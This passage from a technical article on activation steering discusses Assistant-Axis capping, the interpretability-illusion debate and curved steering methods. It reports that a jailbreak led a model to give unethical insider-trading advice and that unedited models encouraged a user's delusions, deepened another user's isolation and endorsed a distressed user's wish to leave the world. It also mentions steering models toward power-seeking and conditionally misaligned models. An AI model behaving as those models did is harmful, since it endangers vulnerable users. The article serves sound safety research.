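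The direction of the percentile is also unclear. The default Assistant should lie near the high end of a pool made up mostly of other characters, yet its average is said to be near the 25th percentile. An appendix also describes a cap at the 1st percentile as stricter than one at the 25th, although a floor at the 1st percentile would normally edit fewer responses. Both remarks would make sense if the percentiles count down from the Assistant end, which would put the 25th-percentile floor above about three quarters of the pool instead of one quarter. This is an inference, so anyone repeating the experiment should check the threshold values in the published code.

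### Why one layer was not enough

Lu and colleagues found that they had to cap several layers at once to get useful effects. They give no figures for a single layer, and the narrowest ranges in their sweep covered four layers in Qwen and eight in Llama. The widest ranges did not give the best balance between safety and performance.

By contrast, adding a vector along the same axis at one middle layer did reduce harmful responses significantly. A likely reason is that an added vector can be long enough for some of it to remain after later corrections, while a cap moves an activation only as far as the floor. With a cap at eight consecutive layers, each hook removes any shortfall that has built up since the previous one.

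The best layer ranges begin about 70 percent of the way through each model, after the region where Patrawala and colleagues saw the strongest corrections between layers. Starting there may help a cap's effect persist, but nobody has tested this, and the two papers mostly studied different models.

### Conversations with and without the cap

Lu and colleagues also replayed four conversations with the best settings. In the first, a jailbreak told Qwen to act as a broker of inside information. The unedited model gave unethical advice until a series of ordinary how-to questions brought its projection back to the Assistant's range. It then refused a request about a fake passport in half of the attempts. With the cap, the model still accepted the role but refused harmful requests or suggested legal alternatives.

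The other conversations involved no jailbreak. In one, Qwen encouraged a user who believed they were uncovering an AI's consciousness, even after the user mentioned their family was worried. In another, Qwen presented itself as the only companion of an increasingly isolated user. In the last, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. With the cap, Qwen answered the first user more cautiously and encouraged the second to connect with other people, and Llama treated the third user's messages as signs of serious distress.

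These are selected examples, and every replay used the same user messages, so later messages respond to things the capped model never wrote. Lu and colleagues found that this did not disrupt the conversations much, but a real user might have reacted differently to the capped replies. *Assistant Axis* (Lu, 2026), an online demonstration, lets visitors compare the default and capped versions of Llama 3.3 70B on their own messages.

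### Capping along the first principal component

An appendix to the paper repeats the experiment with the first principal component of persona space in place of the mean difference. Capping along the principal component reduced harmful responses less than capping along the mean difference in both models, although the main text describes the two directions as equally effective. The best layers were mostly earlier in both models, and the most effective threshold in Qwen was the 1st percentile instead of the 25th.

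The effects on performance are harder to compare, because Lu and colleagues ran this version with faster software that by itself lowered scores by 2 to 3 percent. They also found that the first component in Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of Llama 3.3 70B, did not clearly separate the Assistant from other characters.

### Later work on capping

Later studies have borrowed or examined parts of the method rather than repeating the experiment. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* uses a similar cap to keep a steered model writing coherent English. At each layer, the researchers record cosine similarities while the model describes a concept and while it acts the concept out, then set that layer's floor midway between the tails of the two distributions. Lu and colleagues use their cap for a different purpose.

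Danilov and colleagues found features that separate detached answers from immersion in a role or story, and consider them related to drift along the Assistant Axis. Strong emotion from a user could activate these features even in the default Assistant. Gemma switched immediately, while Llama drifted over several turns. These results support the view that persona drift occurs in other models, but they do not test the cap.

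*assistant axis detection of persona drift in conditionally misaligned models*, a funding request on Manifund, proposes to study why the axis failed to detect drift in models that misbehave only under certain conditions. The request is weak evidence and concerns detection, but capping would also fail to prevent bad behaviour that leaves the projection in the normal range.

Lu and colleagues acknowledge further limits to their study. They studied no frontier models, mixture-of-experts models or models trained for long reasoning, and they switched off Qwen's thinking mode. They also doubt that a single linear direction captures everything about the Assistant.

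### One subspace for all layers or one for each

The simplest way to clamp several layers is to find a subspace at one layer and use it everywhere. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* did this with a single direction, removing it at every layer. Qwen-7B then gave in to users' objections about a quarter less often. The same edit had no effect on a model from another family, although a probe detected the behaviour about equally well in both. The direction may have been wrong for most of the layers, or the behaviour may also depend on other directions, and the experiment doesn't show which.

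Editing every layer can also harm an undamaged model. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) uses lesions, deliberate damage to a model, to imitate disorders such as aphasia. For each of 54 lesions, the researchers removed the associated direction after every layer of an undamaged model, and the model's answer changed every time. Clamping to a normal baseline or a cap should be gentler than removal, but this result is still a reason to edit no more layers than necessary.

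When a behaviour's direction changes between layers, clamping the direction from one layer only partly corrects the activation at another. Suppose the unit directions u at layer 10 and v at layer 20 have a cosine similarity of 0.7, and an activation at layer 20 differs from the baseline by 10 along v. Its gap along u is then 7. Clamping u at layer 20 removes 7u, which reduces the gap along v by 7 × 0.7 = 4.9. About half the gap remains, and the edit also moves the activation by 5 orthogonally to v.

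For subspaces of rank k with projectors P₁ and P₂, the corresponding measure of overlap is

trace(P₁P₂) / k

where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and averages k/d for random ones in d dimensions. If it stays near 1 across the chosen layers, a shared subspace is reasonable. Otherwise each layer needs its own, and Lu and colleagues computed a separate Assistant Axis at every layer. The baseline usually has to differ between layers in either case.

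### Calibrating several layers together

Clamping an early layer changes the activations that reach every later hook, so subspaces and baselines recorded from the unedited model may no longer match them. Lu and colleagues took their thresholds from responses generated without clamping. When the first hook raises the lowest projections to its floor, the projections at the next layer will probably be higher than in those recordings. The next layer's floor will then edit a smaller share of tokens than its percentile.

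Averages are less sensitive to this problem. Suppose the next layer adds 2 − 0.5x to a projection of x. Honest replies that average 4 at the first layer then also average 4 at the second, and replies clamped to exactly 4 stay at 4, so the recorded average still matches. If the first clamp sets the projection to zero instead, the next layer changes it to 2, and a second clamp to the recorded average of 4 works against the first. Real layers are not linear, so even averages will match only approximately.

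A safer method is to calibrate from the earliest layer upwards. The researcher finds the subspace and baseline for the first layer, switches on that clamp, runs the same texts again and records the activations at the next layer. A full clamp removes the variance inside the first subspace, so repeating PCA on these activations gives components that describe what the next layer wrote back, together with variation that the first clamp never touched. Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping the subspaces from the unedited model and recalibrating only the baselines. Refitting the subspaces may catch more of the behaviour, but it also overwrites more of the stream.

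Strength and the number of layers interact too. If later layers write nothing back, a partial clamp at α = 0.25 leaves 75 percent of the original gap after one layer and 10 percent after eight. If each layer instead adds a constant amount w to the gap, repeated clamping settles at a remaining gap of

w(1 − α)/α

which is 3w at α = 0.25, w at α = 0.5 and zero for a full clamp. A comparison of narrow and wide ranges at the same α therefore changes the total strength as well as the number of layers.

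The hooks can also record how far they move the activations at each layer. If the first full clamp moves them by 7 on average and the later ones by 0.2, little is returning to the subspace and most of the later hooks are probably unnecessary. If every hook makes a large edit, the model keeps writing the component back, and removing hooks one at a time will show which ones affect its behaviour. If the later edits are tiny but the behaviour remains, clamping the same subspaces at more layers is unlikely to help.

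## What a change in behaviour shows about the subspace

Suppose a researcher clamps a PCA subspace for sycophancy and the model stops agreeing with false statements. A reader might draw any of three conclusions, each of which needs different evidence: that the edit changes the behaviour, that the model normally uses this subspace to produce the behaviour, or that the subspace represents only sycophancy.

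To show that the edit changes the behaviour, the researcher has to compare the model's answers with and without the edit on new prompts, and rule out that any similar disturbance would have the same effect. This evidence is enough for someone who only wants a less sycophantic model.

Showing that the unedited model normally uses the subspace requires evidence that earlier layers write the relevant information into it, that later layers read that information, and that ordinary variation in the subspace correlates with ordinary variation in behaviour.

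The subspace represents only sycophancy if clamping it leaves everything else unchanged, including closely related behaviours. Tests can refute this claim but never fully prove it. The character-counting study came close to proving a similar claim for its narrow task, since its clamp did substantial damage only to predictions of line breaks.

### An edit that works through a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how an edit can change the output as intended through a subspace the model does not normally use. They studied activation patching, the subspace interchange described earlier, which is a full clamp whose baseline is the activation from another run.

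Their smallest example is a network that copies a number x to its output. It computes three hidden values, h = (x, 0, x), and then

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

Only h₃ carries x to the output. The direction of h₁ is causally disconnected, because h₁ contains x but the output does not depend on it. The direction of h₂ is dormant, meaning that h₂ is always zero although changing it would change the output.

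Now let the input be 1, so that h = (1, 0, 1), and patch from a run with input 5, where h = (5, 0, 5). The patch uses the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the disconnected and dormant directions:

1. The projections on v are 1/√2 and 5/√2. The difference, 4/√2, comes entirely from h₁.
2. The patch adds this difference along v, which is (2, 2, 0).
3. The activation becomes (3, 2, 1).
4. The output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5.

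| What the patch replaces | Edited activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The projection on (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| h₁ and h₂ together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

The disconnected direction, h₁, carries information about the input, while the dormant direction, h₂, can affect the output. Patching along v combines the two and changes the output just as patching h₃ does, so v and h₃ can't be distinguished from the output alone. The effect of v disappears when the patch replaces both h₁ and h₂, because h₂ then gets its usual value of zero.

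Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to", where the right ending is "Mary". The patch was meant to switch the order of the names. They searched for directions with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to look for a direction whose patch changes the answer as intended.

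One search covered the 3,072 hidden values in layer 8's MLP, and another covered the residual stream after that layer. A matrix maps these hidden values to an update with 768 coordinates, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space cannot affect the MLP's output. The table gives the share of the model's preference for the correct name that each patch removed. A share above 100 percent means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

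| Patch | Inside the MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at this point | −8% | 123.6% |

No part of the residual stream is fully disconnected, so for the residual-stream direction the researchers removed the part that three attention heads important for this task do not read. That direction kept most of its effect, while the MLP direction lost most of its effect. Subspaces of 100 dimensions in the MLP gave similar results. When the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they still found a direction there, and its effect was even stronger.

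### The published reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations naturally vary along disconnected directions too, so a direction that faithfully follows the computation can have a large disconnected part.

To show this, they apply the test to h₃, the direction in the toy network that everyone agrees is faithful. Removing its disconnected part leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with that vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so h₃ fails the test.

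This counterexample depends on the vector's length, which is 0.45, whereas a patch along a direction uses a vector of length 1. After rescaling to length 1, the vector gives the full output of 5, and so does the corresponding part of (1, 1, 0)/√2. The rescaled test therefore can't distinguish the faithful direction from the misleading one when there is only one output number. This derived result contradicts a footnote in which Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the apparent illusion larger.

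Makelov and colleagues point out that rotating the toy network's hidden space can swap the roles of its directions. They also consider whether GPT-2's MLP contains two meaningful subspaces whose effects normally cancel. They think this is less likely, partly because such directions exist even with random weights.

In their reply, Wu and colleagues also criticise the experiments. The MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They add that the preference measure can change even when the answers don't. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, for example, the measure shows a reduction of about 50 percent. The original paper defends the measure by arguing that three components with such an effect could together change the answer. In another experiment, on factual recall, DAS learned each direction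 from one pair of facts and was tested on the same pair, so it may have overfitted.

The two groups disagree much less about the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search in GPT-2, patches in the residual stream changed about 70 percent of answers, while patches in the MLP changed 4 percent. Their reply makes a good case that having a disconnected part does not by itself discredit a direction. But a changed output still does not show that the model normally uses the direction, because replacing the whole MLP activation had almost none of the intended effect.

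### How far the argument applies to a clamp

The algebra carries over directly. In the toy network, let the baseline be the activation for an input of b, and clamp (1, 1, 0)/√2 with strength α. The output is then

y = (1 − α)x + αb

A full clamp fixes the output at b for every input, and a partial clamp moves it smoothly towards b. Steady control over the whole range of strengths is therefore no evidence that the model normally uses the subspace. (This, too, is a derivation.)

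*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* also tests an edit that is nearly a clamp to zero. ROME, a method from 2022, changes a fact in a model by editing one MLP weight matrix. The researchers imitated its edits in GPT-2 XL by replacing the MLP's hidden activation h with

h − (v·h)v

where v may have any length. In the notation used for clamps, this moves the activation towards zero along v with strength |v|². From layer 20 to layer 35, the imitation behaved much like ROME. After the researchers removed the disconnected part of v, the edit raised the probability of the new, false answer by less than a thousandth of the possible amount.

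Clamping a PCA subspace of the residual stream is less prone to this problem, because information from earlier components cannot bypass the edit at that token. PCA also gives no weight to directions in which the recorded activations never vary, provided that each chosen component has nonzero variance. In the toy network, PCA would return (1, 0, 1)/√2, and clamping along this direction gives (b, 0, b), the network's normal state for input b.

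This protection is incomplete. A direction that barely varies in ordinary use may vary across an unusual set of contrast prompts. PCA does not use the model's output, but a researcher who tries many layers and ranks and keeps the combination that changes behaviour most is still selecting the subspace by its effect.

A dormant pathway does not rule out using a subspace for steering alone. Makelov and colleagues make a similar point about fact editing, which is meant to change the model. A successful edit does not show that the fact was stored in the edited layer. A dormant pathway may still be a practical risk, because the model's normal operation does not show how the pathway behaves on other inputs.

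They found two pieces of evidence that the model normally uses the residual-stream direction. Attention heads known to supply the name position wrote to it. The direction from DAS also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the later heads' attention was most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors. For a PCA subspace, one could similarly measure how much of the behaviour's gradient with respect to h lies inside it.

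### Predicting an error without correcting it

The toy network's h₁ has the opposite problem, because a probe could read x from it perfectly but editing it changes nothing. *Detection Without Correction*, published in April 2026, looked for a similar gap in hallucination, where a model gives a fabricated answer. It covers 500 trivia questions and seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters.

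The researchers reduced the activations with PCA and trained probes to separate correct from incorrect answers. They took the difference between the two class means in the PCA space, converted it back to a residual-stream vector and added it at one layer. They edited only position zero, after the model has read the question and before it produces any answer token. They tried six strengths, from −3 to +3 standard deviations. None of the 42 combinations of model and strength corrected any wrong answer. Steering at the final layer instead did not help either.

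Detection was also weak. The best probes had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.58 to 0.73, depending on the model. AUC is the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen correct one, so chance is 0.5. In all five models with at least 410 million parameters, the model's output probabilities predicted errors better than the probes did.

The result does not show that a strongly predictive direction is useless for control. The paper offers two explanations: the direction may only correlate with hallucination, or an edit at one layer and one position may be the wrong kind of intervention. The test also counted only the right answer as a success, so a model that had never learned a fact would have failed even if it replied "I don't know".

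A rate of exactly zero is also surprising, because the published accuracies imply roughly 2,400 wrong answers across the seven models, and random disturbances would normally correct a few of them. The paper does not report a random-direction control or how often steering changed the answers at all, so a reader cannot tell whether the direction was ineffective or the edit was too weak. It also did not test a clamp, or any edit that continued during the answer.

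### What the controls exclude

Clamping a random subspace of equal rank tests whether clamping any k dimensions would have the same effect. This test is usually easy to pass because clamping a random subspace moves the activation much less, as the edit-size formula showed. Raising the strength of the random clamp is a poor remedy because it overshoots the baseline. If the random clamp at α = 1 moves the activation one eleventh as far as the real clamp, α = 11 would match the distance, but the activation would end up on the other side of the baseline, ten times as far from it within that subspace as it started.

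A random edit of equal size deals with this mismatch. One way to construct it, derived here from the clamp formula, is to compute the real edit for each token and apply it along k random orthonormal directions, the columns of a matrix U:

h′ = h − αUVᵀ(h − b)

The random edit changes each token's activation by the same distance as the clamp. If it leaves the behaviour unchanged, the size of the change cannot explain the clamp's effect. The match is imperfect because the random edit usually makes the activation longer. Suppose an activation of length 13 has a part of length 5 inside the subspace. A full clamp to zero shortens the activation to 12, while the random edit lengthens it to about 13.9, so normalisation affects the two differently. The two controls have different weaknesses, so it is worth running both.

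Unrelated tasks, such as mathematics or general knowledge, show whether the clamp damages the model in general. Scores on these tasks can stay the same even if the clamp makes the model disagree with everyone, so the tests should also include closely related behaviours. For sycophancy, these could be prompts in which the user is right, or requests for feedback on work that deserves praise. If the clamp changes these answers too, the subspace represents something broader than sycophancy.

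Testing on held-out prompts rules out effects that depend on the particular examples used to find the subspace. It also corrects for choosing the best of many settings. If 40 settings all have a true success rate of 50 percent and the researcher tests each on 100 separate prompts, the best will score about 61 percent by chance. On new prompts, that setting would score about 50 percent.

None of these controls reliably detects a dormant pathway. Random directions would rarely activate it, and unrelated tasks may not involve it. Held-out sentences can also miss it, since the MLP direction in GPT-2 kept its effect on sentences with new names, objects, places and wording. Checking for a dormant pathway requires evidence about what writes to the subspace and what reads from it.

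### Steering along a curve

A clamp can also mislead when the subspace is right but the baseline is a point the model's activations never reach. This happens easily when activations lie on a curve. Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. Their average is the centre, which corresponds to no day. The midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre, far from both Tuesday and Wednesday.

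In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested such paths in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and recorded its activations at layer 28. They reduced the activations to 64 principal components, averaged them for each correct answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They did the same for the model's output probabilities to get a second curve of natural answers.

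They then replaced the activation with each of 50 points on a path from one average to another. One path followed the curve and the other was a straight line. Within the 64 dimensions, both amount to a full clamp with a sliding baseline. The table shows how far the resulting output probabilities were from the curve of natural answers, added up along the path:

| Task | Curved path | Straight path |
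|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, the curved path stayed 2.8 times closer. The most likely answer moved through the days in order along the curved path. Along the straight path, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the middle an unrelated word was sometimes more likely than any day.

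The researchers also searched for activations that would produce a natural sequence of answers. The paths they found followed the fitted activation curve more closely than a straight line did, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages. This supports the view that the curve matters to the computation.

The straight and curved paths start and end at the same averages, so the curve's advantage applies only to the settings in between. A full clamp to the average for one day doesn't need the curve, but a partial clamp or a baseline that moves in a straight line may. Wurgaft and colleagues chose concepts with a known order and answers in which the concept appears directly. They leave open whether refusal or sycophancy has a comparable curve, and how to find one without knowing the order in advance.

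### Curveball steering and clusters of activations

*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) applied a curved method to such broader behaviours. The method uses kernel PCA, which finds components after a non-linear transformation, here based on polynomials of degree 2 or 3. It moves the activation along the difference between two class means in the transformed space, converts the result back approximately, and restores any part of the original activation that the transformation could not represent.

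They compared this with adding an ordinary mean difference in two small models. The first four rows show the largest increase in the probability of the target answer, in percentage points, and the last four show the increase in a judge's score out of 100:

| Behaviour | Llama-3.2-1B, Curveball | Llama-3.2-1B, linear | Phi-3.5-mini, Curveball | Phi-3.5-mini, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
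| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Accepting correction | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

According to the abstract, Curveball steering "consistently outperforms" linear steering, but it won only ten of the sixteen comparisons, lost five and tied one. Some of its largest wins were on Phi, where linear steering barely changed the multiple-choice answers, so the linear settings there may have been poor. The comparison uses each method's largest shift, without matching the size of the edits.

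To explain why Curveball outperformed linear steering in some cases, Raval and colleagues grouped Llama's activations for one behaviour, accepting correction, into clusters and computed a steering vector for each. These vectors pointed in quite different directions from the overall mean difference. But Curveball performed worse than linear steering on this behaviour in Llama, so adapting to clusters does not guarantee better control.

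Clusters matter because a clamp uses the same baseline for all of them. Suppose honest replies form two clusters in a rank-2 subspace, with short corrections near (−6, 4) and longer explanations near (−6, −4). Their average is (−6, 0), where no honest replies lie. If only the first coordinate relates to honesty, a rank-1 clamp to −6 works for both clusters, while a rank-2 clamp to the average also erases the difference between a correction and an explanation.

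If both coordinates are necessary, each cluster could have its own baseline, and the hook could clamp each token to the nearest one. A sycophantic token at (−2, 3) would then move to (−6, 4) instead of (−6, 0). However, tokens near the boundary between clusters could switch baselines after a tiny change in their coordinates. None of these studies tests this kind of clamp.
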